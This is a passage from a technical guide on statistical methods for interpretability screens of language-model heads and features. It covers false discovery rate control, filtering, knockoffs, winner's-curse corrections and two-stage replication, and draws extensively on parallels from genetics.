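Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Tests of patching effects are rarely independent, because every component is tested on the same prompts and an unusual prompt can shift many scores at once.

Correlated scores can make false leads come in groups without changing their average number. Suppose the 950 ineffective heads in the example form 95 groups of ten, and the heads in each group always have identical scores. At a fixed cutoff of 0.324, the average number of false leads is still about 0.6. But about 94% of studies have none, and nearly all the others have ten, which would make up about two thirds of the shortlist. To check for this pattern with the coin-flip test, the researcher can flip all components together and record how many pass the cutoff in each round. The average of these counts estimates the expected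 number of false leads, and their spread shows whether false leads come in groups.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the guarantee still holds under a form of positive dependence. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, it holds if no ineffective component's score is negatively correlated with any other component's score. The scores of effective components can be correlated with each other in any way. Networks may not meet this condition, because two heads that push the answer in opposite directions on the same prompts can have negatively correlated errors.

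For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli offer a correction that divides q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

This sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 components and about 15 for 2.1 million. In the example, the correction lowers a 10% target to 1.3%, and the procedure would usually keep one head or none. Benjamini and Yekutieli say the correction is very often unnecessary and too conservative.

Correlations between normally distributed scores can push the uncorrected procedure's false discovery rate above its target, even in two-sided tests, which look for effects in either direction. Statisticians long believed that this could not happen in two-sided tests, but *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, a hidden factor moves the ineffective components one way and the effective ones the other,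 and a 1% target gives a false discovery rate above 1.04%. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs worse cases. With a 10% target, the rate can reach at least 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. Nobody has established the true maximum.

In *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, Shang and Guo (2026) proved that the inflation cannot keep growing with the number of tests if correlations fade with distance along a sequence. That condition suits positions on a genome better than features in a dictionary, which have no natural order. The bound is also loose. In their numerical examples with no real effects and a 10% target, the upper limit it places on the rate is never below 97%.

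A false-lead rate of 15% instead of 10% would hardly change which heads to study next. For most screens, incorrect p-values and false leads that occur in groups are greater practical dangers.

### Filtering before testing

Each limit is qk/m, where m is the number of components tested, so testing fewer components raises the limits. Suppose a filter removes 700 of the 1,000 heads, and only five of those 700 are real. At a 10% target, the procedure would then keep about 13 heads, 12 of them real, compared with five real heads without the filter.

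Filtering on the scores themselves invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the researcher keeps the 100 heads with the highest patching scores and runs the procedure on those 100, using the same prompts. About 65 of them have no effect, but every one has a p-value of 0.07 or less. The limit for the hundredth head is now 10%, so the procedure keeps all 100, about 65% of which are false leads. The mistake is setting m to 100 after comparing 1,000 heads. *Filtering, FDR and power* (van Iterson, Boer and Menezes, 2010) gives the general rule that the correction is biased unless the filter removes true nulls evenly across the range of p-values.

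In *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) worked out which filters are harmless. The test statistic for a component without an effect must have the same distribution whatever the value of the filter statistic. The filter helps only if the two statistics are related for components that do have an effect.

They tested this on the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. The filter removed genes whose activity varied little across all the patients, regardless of who had the mutation, and a t-test then compared the two groups. At a 10% target for the false discovery rate, filtering increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Removing half the genes at random cut the number of discoveries by about half, so the benefit depended on which genes were removed. Filtering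 on average activity was much less useful and lost discoveries once it removed more than a quarter of the genes.

The same idea applies to sparse autoencoder features. A researcher who wants features that distinguish refusals from ordinary answers can first discard those that are rarely active across all prompts. This filter doesn't use the labels, so a test that shuffles the labels remains valid. Discarding features because they are rarely active on refusals does use the labels. Bourgon and colleagues show that a similar filter, which keeps a gene if its average is high in at least one group, gives the remaining genes with no real difference between groups more extreme test statistics than expected under the standard distribution.

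A filter that ignores the labels can still invalidate the test. In one of their counterexamples, the filter sorts the samples into two clusters by gene activity, then keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters. If some genes differ strongly between the real groups, the clusters will reproduce those groups, and the filter will select genes for the same differences the test measures. Another counterexample combines the otherwise harmless variance filter with a test that pools information about noise across genes. The filter removes the least noisy genes, which distorts the pooled estimate and makes the p-values too small.

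In patching studies, researchers can filter components by their average absolute effect and then run the coin-flip test on the same prompts. This is equivalent to a label-blind filter because reversing the sign of an effect doesn't change its absolute value. It relies on the symmetry that the coin-flip test already assumes. The filter would be nearly useless for the 1,000 invented heads, whose average absolute effects are almost the same whether or not a head has a real effect. But it could remove a great many features that are inactive on every prompt.

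### Weighting instead of discarding

A filter discards a component even if it falls just below the threshold. Independent hypothesis weighting, which Ignatiadis and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses side information more gradually. As Bioconductor's *Introduction to IHW* describes, each component gets a weight, the weights average 1, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure runs on the p-values after each is divided by its weight.

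For example, a researcher might give the 200 most active features a weight of 3 and the other 800 a weight of 0.5. A p-value of 0.0009 then counts as 0.0003 in the active group and 0.0018 in the other. A rarely active feature can still make the shortlist if its result is very strong.

Like a filter, the side information may predict which components have an effect, but it must not be related to the p-values of components that have none. Layer and overall activity are reasonable candidates. The method chooses the weights that produce the most discoveries in the data, which could cause overfitting. According to *Weighted multiple testing procedures in genome-wide association studies*, it avoids this by splitting the components at random into several parts and setting the weights for each part using only the others.

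Preselection can also invalidate this method. *Chicdiff* detects changes in how distant parts of a chromosome make contact. It tests contacts that an earlier step selected as significant, so their p-values are often not uniform under the null. It therefore learns the weights from contacts drawn at random from the full data. An interpretability study that starts from someone else's list of interesting features has the same problem.

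### Knockoffs

Suppose one feature responds to the word "awful" and predicts that a film review is negative. A second feature is often active on the same sentences but adds no information beyond the first. Both are associated with negative reviews when tested separately, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure will correctly keep both. A researcher who wants only features that add information needs to test a different null hypothesis, that a feature carries no further information about the outcome given all the other features.

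Knockoffs test that hypothesis. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature's activations. Swapping any set of features with their copies must not change the joint distribution of all the originals and copies, and the copies must contain no information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. The copy of the second feature is therefore as correlated with the "awful" feature as the second feature is, and it predicts negative reviews just as well, so the test would select the second feature only by chance.

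The researcher fits one model that predicts the outcome from all the originals and copies together. Each feature then gets a statistic

W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.

For a feature that adds nothing, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many false leads have W at or above t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

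(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 40 features have W of at least 0.2 and three have W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a 10% target. Because of the added 1, the method can't return a list of fewer than ten features at that target.

### Knockoffs applied to Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether people had labelled each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features to estimate the correlations reliably, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This filter ignores the labels, so it does not weaken error control, but it leaves 98% of the features untested.

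A logistic regression on the 512 features and their copies gave values of W from −0.445 to 1.553. At a 10% target, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the tested features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives.

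That last statement treats an average as a limit on one list. The method limits the expected share of false leads over repeated studies, so the share among these 129 features could be higher. The list also depends on the random numbers used to make the copies, and the study used only one random seed. Repeating the procedure with other seeds would show which features are selected consistently.

Even the average depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar built each copy as a combination of the original features plus random noise, chosen to reproduce their covariances. This meets the exchange condition if the activations follow a joint normal distribution with those covariances. Sparse autoencoder activations are far from normally distributed. The feature with the third-highest W is exactly zero on all but 5.2% of the sentences, whereas its copy is nonzero almost everywhere.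 Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the normal model is a stand-in, but says in the list of contributions that the guarantee doesn't assume normality.

If the exchange condition fails, W may not be symmetric for features that add nothing, so the actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. A researcher could check this by simulation, keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a known set of features, and counting how often the method selects features outside that set.

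Even if the copies are perfect, it doesn't follow that 75% of the features are noise. Missing the threshold is weak evidence that a feature adds nothing. In the study, 332 of the 512 features had a positive W, so at most 180 had a negative one. If the features that add nothing are split evenly between positive and negative values, they account for at most about 180 of the positive ones, and at least 150 or so belong to informative features. The selected list should contain about 117 of these, so a few dozen others probably missed the threshold. A feature can also carry a lot of information about sentiment but add none because it duplicates another feature.

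Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative W as "actively misleading". About half of the features that add nothing should have negative W by chance, and the method uses these negative values to estimate the number of false leads. Chance is enough to explain the five most negative values, which range from −0.297 to −0.445.

The reported separation between the groups is also weak evidence. The average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, but Enkhbayar had used W to select them. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. The regression's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences used to fit it, so it does not measure how well these features would predict sentiment in new sentences.

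This study tested whether features were associated with a human label and did not use Pythia's output. A feature that detects the word "awful" would pass whether or not the model uses it to predict anything. Enkhbayar notes that the association need not be causal, and Guo and colleagues point out that this kind of selection does not test the effects of interventions. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the FDFI features whose steering effects were only a few per cent of the predicted size had all passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which had controlled false leads about association. To control false leads about a feature's effect on the output, researchers have to compute the p-values from interventions.

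## Correcting the effect sizes of the shortlist

The procedures for choosing a shortlist do not correct the exaggeration in its measured effects. Measuring the effects again on fresh prompts would give unbiased estimates, but fresh prompts are not always available. When they are not, statistical corrections can remove some of the exaggeration using only the screening data. The better corrections use the scores of all the components, including those the screen rejected.

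### The average true effect behind a score

Suppose a head in the 1,000-head example scores 0.28. If the study were repeated many times, each repetition would have an average of 4.4 heads scoring between 0.27 and 0.29. Of these, 2.9 would have a true effect of 0.2 and 1.5 would have no effect. A head with this score therefore has about a 66% chance of having a true effect of 0.2, and the average true effect of such heads is 0.66 × 0.2 = 0.13.

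For any score x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the head is real:

P(real | x) = 50 φ((x − 0.2)/0.1) / [50 φ((x − 0.2)/0.1) + 950 φ(x/0.1)],

where φ is again the height of the standard bell curve. At a score of 0.20, the probability is 28% and the corrected effect is 0.06. At 0.40, it is 96% and the corrected effect is 0.19. Across the whole shortlist of 47 heads, the corrected effects average 0.11, which matches the true average. The cutoff does not appear in the formula, so a head gets the same correction whether the researcher keeps 47 heads or six.

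The figure of 0.13 averages over two possibilities, an effect of 0.2 and no effect, so no head in the example has an effect of 0.13. A researcher who planned a follow-up around 0.13 would collect about 360 prompt pairs, although 155 are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a head with an effect of 0.2.

In a real study, nobody knows in advance that 50 heads have an effect of 0.2. But real effects spread the scores out more than noise alone would, so empirical Bayes methods can estimate the distribution of true effects from all the scores, then use it to correct each score.

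The simplest version assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance A. The average squared score should then be A + s², where s is the standard error, so subtracting s² gives an estimate of A. The corrected effect is

x · A / (A + s²).

*The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* explains that this is essentially the James–Stein estimator, which statisticians first justified without a Bayesian argument. In the example, the average squared score is 0.012 and s² is 0.01. That leaves 0.002 for A, and every score shrinks to a sixth of its value. A score of 0.40 becomes 0.07, far below the correct 0.19. The method reduces the total error over all 1,000 heads, but it shrinks the top few too much, because a bell curve poorly describes 950 zeros and 50 larger effects.

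### Tweedie's formula

Tweedie's formula requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of true effects. Bradley Efron examined its use against selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) and traced the first report of it to Robbins in 1956.

Let g(μ) be the unknown distribution of true effects. If the noise is normal, the density of scores at x is

f(x) = ∫ g(μ) · (1/s) φ((x − μ)/s) dμ.

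Differentiating the bell curve with respect to x multiplies it by (μ − x)/s². Dividing f′(x) by f(x) therefore gives the average of (μ − x)/s² among components that scored x. Rearranging,

E[μ | x] = x + s² · f′(x)/f(x).

The formula no longer contains the distribution g, so the researcher can correct a score using only its standard error and the slope of the logarithm of the score density at that score.

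In the example, about 7.7 heads should score between 0.19 and 0.20, and 6.6 between 0.20 and 0.21. The density falls at a relative rate of about 14.4 per unit of score, so the correction at 0.20 is 0.01 × 14.4 = 0.144. This leaves 0.056, the same answer as Bayes' rule. When the density falls steeply, many components have slightly lower scores, so a component at 0.20 is more likely to have got there through favourable noise.

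Forde and colleagues describe how geneticists estimate the slope. They sort the scores into bins of equal width, count the scores in each, fit a smooth curve to the counts and differentiate its logarithm. If they knew the true density, no other method would have a lower average squared error over all the variants. But the density is hardest to estimate in the tails, where there are few scores, and the tails contain the components whose scores a researcher most wants to correct.

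### Why the rejected scores matter

If a second model had the same 50 real heads but only 50 ineffective ones, a score of 0.20 would shrink to 0.18 instead of 0.06, and a score of 0.28 to 0.19 instead of 0.13. The scores would shrink less only because the researcher screened fewer ineffective heads.

The rejected scores help a researcher estimate the density that Tweedie's formula requires. The formula needs only the density near the score being corrected, which could in principle be estimated from the shortlist, but 47 scores are too few to give a reliable slope, especially next to the cutoff, where the data stop. If a study publishes only its top ten components, other researchers cannot make this correction.

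Saving everything takes little space. A score and a standard error for each of 2.1 million features would fill about 17 megabytes.

### Adaptive shrinkage

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) adds the assumption that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so that small effects are more common than large ones. This makes the distribution easier to estimate. The method, called adaptive shrinkage, represents the distribution as a mixture of exact zeros and many bell curves centred on zero, with widths fixed in advance from very narrow to very wide. The software finds the mixing proportions that best fit the scores, with a penalty that favours a large share of zeros. Bayes' rule then gives a full range of plausible effects for each component.

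The invented heads violate the single-peak assumption, since their effects peak at both 0 and 0.2. When Stephens simulated sets of 1,000 effects from a distribution with two peaks, the method slightly underestimated the share of zeros. Real components probably have effects of many sizes, which makes a single peak more plausible. The assumption applies to the full set of components, so a researcher can't run the method on a shortlist alone.

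The method also produces a local false sign rate for each component. This is the probability of being wrong about the direction of an effect after making the best guess:

lfsr = min[P(μ ≥ 0 | data), P(μ ≤ 0 | data)].

If an effect is negative with probability 0.95, zero with probability 0.03 and positive with probability 0.02, the best guess of its sign is "negative" and the rate is 0.05. The probability that the effect is exactly zero, called the local false discovery rate, is 0.03.

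Stephens prefers the false sign rate because data can't distinguish a zero effect from a minuscule one. For a component that scores exactly 0, the local false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how many true zeros the researcher assumes. If positive and negative effects are equally common, the false sign rate is at least 0.5 regardless of that assumption, because a score of 0 gives no information about direction. The false sign rate therefore suits attention heads, whose mean effects are almost never exactly zero. But with enough prompts, even a head with a true effect of 0.02 could have a very low false sign rate. A researcher who has set a minimum effect should instead use the same output to calculate the probability that the true effect exceeds that minimum.

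Adaptive shrinkage uses each component's standard error. In one of Stephens's simulations, half the measurements were ten times as noisy as the rest. Including them made the precise measurements look less significant under two existing methods, but not under adaptive shrinkage. A screen that mixes common and rare features could have the same problem. However, the basic version of adaptive shrinkage assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. A head that matters a lot on some prompts and little on others may have both a large mean effect and a large standard error. Stephens offers an extension in which larger effects tend to have larger standard errors.

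### Corrections based on the cutoff or on resampling

Conditional likelihood corrects each component separately, using only its score, its standard error and the cutoff. For a two-sided cutoff c, it looks for the true effect μ that maximises

φ((x − μ)/s) / [Φ((μ − c)/s) + Φ((−μ − c)/s)].

The numerator is proportional to the chance of observing the score, and the denominator is the chance of passing the cutoff in either direction. Forde and colleagues credit Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) with an early method of this kind for studies that compare patients with healthy people. The method greatly reduced the bias even in small studies but left the estimates slightly too low.

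The bootstrap correction simulates the selection. For each component, the researcher draws a new score from a bell curve centred on its observed score, then ranks the components by their new scores. The component ranked first will usually have a new score above its observed score, and the difference estimates how much selection inflates the score at that rank. The researcher calculates this difference for every rank, smooths the differences, and subtracts each one from the observed score at the same rank.

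A third method, FDR inverse quantile transformation (FIQT), first adjusts the p-values for the number of tests using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It then replaces each score with the one that would have the adjusted p-value in a single test. In the example, a score of 0.28 has a two-sided p-value of 0.005, which rises to 0.33 after adjustment, so FIQT replaces the score with 0.10.

The table gives approximate average results for the 1,000 heads. Conditional likelihood uses cutoffs of 0.2 and −0.2. The first row gives the correct values.

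| Method | Score of 0.20 | Score of 0.28 | Score of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the true mixture | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| One shrinkage factor for all | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Bootstrap | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| FIQT | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Conditional likelihood hardly changes the score of 0.40, because a head with a true effect near 0.4 would almost always pass the cutoff. The method can't account for the fact that this head scored among the highest of 1,000, or that no other head seems to have such a large effect. Forde and colleagues similarly argue that, in genetics, only methods that analyze all the variants together can deal with ranking bias.

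### Which corrections worked on genetic data

Forde and colleagues compared the methods on real data, using the same pairs of UK Biobank results in which they had measured the winner's curse. They corrected the estimates from one set and used the other set's estimates in place of the unknown true effects, allowing for the noise in those estimates. The table gives each method's mean squared error at the strict genome-wide threshold, as a percentage of the error without correction. Each trait has two results because the researchers then swapped the two sets. The conditional likelihood figures are for a version that averages two estimators.

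| Method | Body mass index | Body mass index, swapped | Height | Height, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | 166% | 70% | 250% | 147% |
| Tweedie's formula | 55% | 39% | 77% | 71% |
| Bootstrap | 51% | 39% | 78% | 72% |
| FIQT | 60% | 38% | 81% | 72% |

Conditional likelihood often did worse than no correction, mainly because it overcorrects scores just past the cutoff. The genome-wide threshold is 5.45 standard errors from zero. The correction would shrink a variant's score from 5.5 to about 0.4, even if hundreds of other variants in the study clearly had large effects.

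Forde and colleagues found that the other methods performed similarly, with none clearly best. In their simulations at the strict threshold, the bootstrap lowered the root mean squared error by 15% on average. Corrections helped most when the threshold was loose. At a threshold of 0.0005, the bootstrap, FIQT and all versions of Tweedie's formula cut the mean squared error on real data by an average of 65% to just over 70%.

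Every correction method did worse than no correction on one of the two type 2 diabetes datasets, which had very few independent signals. The bootstrap tripled the error there. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on Tweedie's formula, the bootstrap or FIQT. Many interpretability shortlists are shorter than that. A researcher can still report corrected effects for a list of ten heads, but should treat them as rough.

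### Intervals after selection

A corrected estimate also needs a margin of error. Stephens refers to a problem that Benjamini and Yekutieli raised in 2005: how to attach confidence intervals to components after selecting them from the same data. Their solution is to widen the intervals according to how selective the screen was. If a researcher keeps R of m components and will accept a share q of intervals that miss the true effect, each interval needs a confidence level of

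1 − Rq/m.

For 47 heads out of 1,000 and a q of 5%, the confidence level is 99.8%, and each interval extends 0.30 on either side of the score instead of 0.196. The interval for a score of 0.28 runs from −0.02 to 0.58. About 97% of the intervals on the shortlist would contain the true effect, compared with about half of the ordinary ones. The guarantee applies to the average share of intervals that miss the true effect over many studies, and its basic form requires independent estimates. The intervals are still centred on the exaggerated scores, so their midpoints are not corrected effects.

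Empirical Bayes intervals move towards zero along with the estimate. They remain valid after selection if the estimated distribution of true effects is accurate. In Stephens's simulations, one-sided 95% bounds usually covered the true effect 92% to 96% of the time. When most real effects had the same sign, coverage for significant positive effects fell to 84–86% in versions that assumed symmetry, but was 92% in an asymmetric version. Most patching effects may well share a sign too, because researchers choose the output measure so that helpful components score positive.

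A third kind of interval conditions on which candidate won. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that these intervals can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are nearly tied. A hybrid method limits the length, but its intervals were overly cautious in the paper's simulations.

### Winners that need no correction

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare two treatments and adopt the better one. When the treatments were equally good or moderately different, the uncorrected estimate exaggerated the benefit of the adopted treatment. The least biased alternative was cross-fitting, which chooses a treatment using one half of the data, measures its effect on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was the least biased. With 50 observations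 per treatment, a gap that large is four standard errors, so the experiment almost always picks the better treatment, selection adds almost no bias, and a correction can only make the estimate worse.

The figure of 0.8 does not apply to a screen of 1,000 heads, where each winner is chosen from many more candidates, but a similar error can occur. Suppose one of the 50 real heads has a true effect of 2.0 instead of 0.2. Its score will be about 20 standard errors from zero, so chance played no part in its selection. The method with one shrinkage factor would still shrink its estimated effect to about 0.75. Berman and colleagues warn that this kind of shrinkage underestimates a candidate that is truly far better than the rest.

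Adaptive shrinkage can avoid most of this problem, because its mixture includes very wide bell curves. Stephens found that versions built from uniform distributions sometimes cut the tail too short and shrank the largest effects too much. If one head dominates a behaviour, the researcher should report its uncorrected effect next to the corrected one. A large gap between the two is a sign that the model of the true effects is wrong when the uncorrected effect is 20 standard errors from zero.

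### Applying the corrections to a network

The evidence for these methods comes from genetics, other statistical applications and simulations. Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers seldom report uncertainty estimates for circuits, and they cite earlier work that used the bootstrap to select edges, not to correct effect sizes. Shrinking component scores is therefore a proposal, and several features of networks could make it fail.

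A correction that pools all the layers can be inaccurate because layers differ in how many real heads they contain. Suppose 45 of the 50 real heads are among the 500 heads in the later half of the model, and five are in the earlier half. A score of 0.28 should then become 0.16 for a late head and 0.05 for an early one, but the pooled correction gives 0.13 for both. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to use side information such as layer, by replacing the density of all scores with the density among components that share the same characteristics. This leaves less data for each estimate. GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, far too few to estimate a separate density curve for each layer, so a researcher would have to group layers or assume that the curve changes smoothly with depth.

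Correlated errors are another difficulty. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that Efron's approach assumes independent estimates, as does most of the literature according to *The projack*. If ten nearly identical features have no effect but all score 0.35 by chance, they form a bump in the distribution of scores. A curve fitted to that bump will be too flat or even rising just below 0.35, so Tweedie's formula will shrink the features' estimates too little or even increase them. Forde and colleagues describe the same problem with genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. Keeping only one variant from each correlated group helped, and the best methods then reduced the error by more than half on average, although this left only two variants in one diabetes dataset and four in the other.

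Interpretability researchers can also use a bootstrap, because they have the effect of every component on every prompt. They can draw prompt pairs at random with replacement, repeat the whole screen on that sample, and compare each winner's score with its average on the roughly 37% of pairs left out. Every component is scored on the same sampled pairs, which preserves the correlations between components. If the prompts come from a few templates, researchers should resample whole templates instead of pairs. Geneticists developed this form of the bootstrap first, but it requires data on individual participants, which are harder to obtain than summary results. Forde and colleagues reported that its estimates were lower on average than those from conditional likelihood but consistently had a smaller root mean squared error.

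Approximation error is harder to handle. In the earlier attribution patching example, the scores had sampling and approximation errors of 0.1 each. A researcher who enters only the sampling error into Tweedie's formula will correct a score of 0.28 to 0.16, but heads that score 0.28 have an average true effect of 0.05. The formula treats the approximation errors as real differences between heads.

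Entering the combined error would fix this only if the approximation errors were random, normally distributed and centred on zero. Attribution patching often makes systematic errors, so researchers should apply these corrections to effects from exact patching. If they can run exact patching on only the shortlist and a random sample of the rejected components, they can still estimate the distribution of effects by weighting each sampled component by the number of rejected components it represents.

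## Confirming the shortlist on fresh prompts

Statistical corrections can fail when their assumptions about the noise or the true effects are wrong. Measuring the shortlist again on fresh prompts requires far fewer assumptions, because luck on the screening prompts doesn't carry over to the fresh ones.

### Fixing the test in advance

A two-stage study screens every component on one set of prompts and tests the shortlist on another. Before the second stage, the researcher writes down the shortlist, the intervention, the output measure, the expected direction of each effect, the number and source of the fresh prompts, and the criterion for success. For a head in the Barcelona example, the researcher might write that patching it should make the right country less likely on 100 new prompt pairs, and that the head is confirmed if it passes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% target across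 the whole shortlist.

The researcher then reports the result for every head on the shortlist, including those that score poorly on the fresh prompts. In the example with 1,000 heads, the average effect of the 47 shortlisted heads would fall from 0.26 on the screening prompts to about 0.11 on fresh ones. A reader who saw only the heads that scored well on the fresh prompts could not tell how much the effects had fallen.

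Guo and colleagues used a split of this kind in their study of feature rankings. They used a selection set of 7,063 prompts to determine which features counted as active, run the statistical tests and choose the candidates for each task. They used an evaluation set of 1,755 prompts for every gradient, intervention and estimate. Both sets covered the same tasks, so the split prevents prompt reuse but doesn't test whether the features matter for other tasks. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* also separates selection from examination. The researchers picked heads with an ablation screen, then ran an audit on held-out prompts to test whether simple classifiers could tell from the heads' outputs which kind of task the model was doing.

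### Why geneticists came to require replication

Geneticists picked candidate genes on biological grounds before they could scan whole genomes cheaply. For depression, the favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for a protein that transports serotonin. Early studies reported promising links and later ones gave inconsistent results, but research continued. Between 1991 and 2016, researchers studied each of 18 candidate genes for depression at least ten times.

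Most of the 103 studies in a review of how genes interact with the environment were far too small. Their median sample was 345 people, but a study would need about 34,100 to have 80% power to detect the strongest single variant from a later genome-wide study of depression. The review also found that 96% of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones.

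Geneticists eventually tested the 18 genes on samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, using a preregistered analysis plan. They examined eight measures of depression and interactions with childhood trauma, poverty and other hardships. Of the 16 most-studied variants, one passed a lenient threshold, with an effect of less than 2% on current symptom scores. None of the interactions passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain these results, because simulations showed that the samples could have detected effects large enough for small studies to find, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random.

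Publication acted as a screen for these genes, even though nobody chose them by scanning the genome. Many teams ran small studies, and the ones with significant results were more likely to be published. Research on other diseases had the same problem. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of the links at least three times, and only six of those replicated consistently.

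In the same year, two US research institutes convened a group of experts to define replication. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, proposed criteria that translate fairly directly to networks:

| Criterion for a genetic variant | Counterpart for a component |
|---|---|
| Sample large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from none | Enough fresh prompts to detect the effect after allowing for the winner's curse |
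| Independent data, preferably not one study cut in two | Prompts that the researcher draws or writes separately |
| Same or very similar trait | Same output measure |
| Similar population, with any differences described | Same kind of prompt, or a stated change |
| Same variant, same direction, similar size of effect | Same head or feature, same direction, similar size of effect |
| Significant under the original genetic model first | Original intervention and test before any variations |

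Geneticists learned from experience to require the same variant. A study of Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, and other European studies seemed to confirm the link, but each study had implicated a different version of the gene. Likewise, if head 6 of a layer fails on fresh prompts and head 7 succeeds, the researcher has a new finding about head 7 that needs its own confirmation.

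The group also asked for the results of every variant tested at each stage and urged journals to publish well-conducted studies that fail to replicate a finding. It said these studies should meet the same criteria as positive ones and have enough statistical power to detect the original effect.

### Confirmation in the example

Suppose the researcher measures the 47 shortlisted heads on 100 fresh prompt pairs and runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% target. The procedure corrects for 47 tests instead of 1,000, because the fresh data had no influence on which heads made the list. A head typically needs a fresh score of about 0.19 to pass. About 15 heads do, 14 of which are real. The share of false leads is about 5%, half the target, because the procedure allows for nearly all 47 heads being false leads, but only 22 are.

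This leaves 11 real heads on the shortlist unconfirmed. The researcher can recover some of them with a joint analysis, which includes the screening data and averages each shortlisted head's score over all 200 pairs. Because the screening data are part of the test, the researcher has to correct for all 1,000 heads, giving the 953 rejected ones a p-value of 1. The p-value limit falls from about 0.03 to about 0.002, but averaging over twice as many pairs more than makes up for the stricter limit. With the joint analysis, the researcher finds about 18 real heads and one false lead.

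Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, found the same pattern in genetics. The joint analysis almost always had more power despite its stricter threshold, even when effect sizes differed between the stages. They recommended it for all two-stage genome-wide studies, especially those that use at least 30% of their samples in the first stage and follow up at least 1% of the variants. The example is well within that range, with half of the prompt pairs in the first stage and 4.7% of the heads in the second. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that a joint analysis gains power by using how far a candidate exceeded the cutoff in the first stage, which a test on only the fresh data ignores.

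Analyzing the screening and fresh prompts jointly is a more efficient way to make discoveries, but it does not replace confirmation. A head that scores 0.40 on the screening prompts and 0.02 on the fresh ones averages 0.21, which is three standard errors from zero, so it passes the joint test. It would be wrong to say that the fresh prompts confirmed the head.

The best design depends on whether prompts or model runs are scarcer. The table compares several designs for the 1,000 heads, all with a 10% target. The designs in the first and last rows have no second stage, and the others use only the fresh data for testing unless stated otherwise. Patching one head on one prompt counts as one run.

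| Design | Patched runs | Real heads found | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs for every head | 100,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Cutoff of 0.2, then 100 fresh pairs | 104,700 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Same data, joint analysis | 104,700 | 18 | 1.2 |
| Cutoff of 0.2, then 400 fresh pairs | 118,800 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Cutoff of 0.1, then 200 fresh pairs | 138,600 | 32 | 2.7 |
| 200 pairs for every head | 200,000 | 26–27 | 2.8 |

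Measuring every head on 200 pairs finds more real heads than either analysis of 100 screening and 100 fresh pairs, but the second 100 pairs then take 100,000 runs instead of 4,700. If new prompts are easy to write, it is better to use those runs to test the shortlist on more fresh pairs or to screen with a looser cutoff. With 400 fresh pairs, the researcher confirms nearly every real head that passed the screen. A looser cutoff of 0.1 passes 42 of the 50 real heads along with 151 false leads, most of which the fresh prompts then remove. Screening with this cutoff and confirming on fresh prompts finds more real heads than measuring all 1,000 on 200 pairs, with about 30% fewer runs.

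If the researcher has only 200 prompt pairs, perhaps because they come from a fixed benchmark, and runs take little compute, the last design in the table is the best of those that need no more than 200 pairs. Splitting the pairs would miss real heads to save compute the researcher can spare. Many geneticists made the same choice once it became cheap to measure every variant in every participant. This design leaves no fresh data, so the researcher has to correct the effect sizes statistically and leave replication to a later study.

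### How many fresh prompts to use

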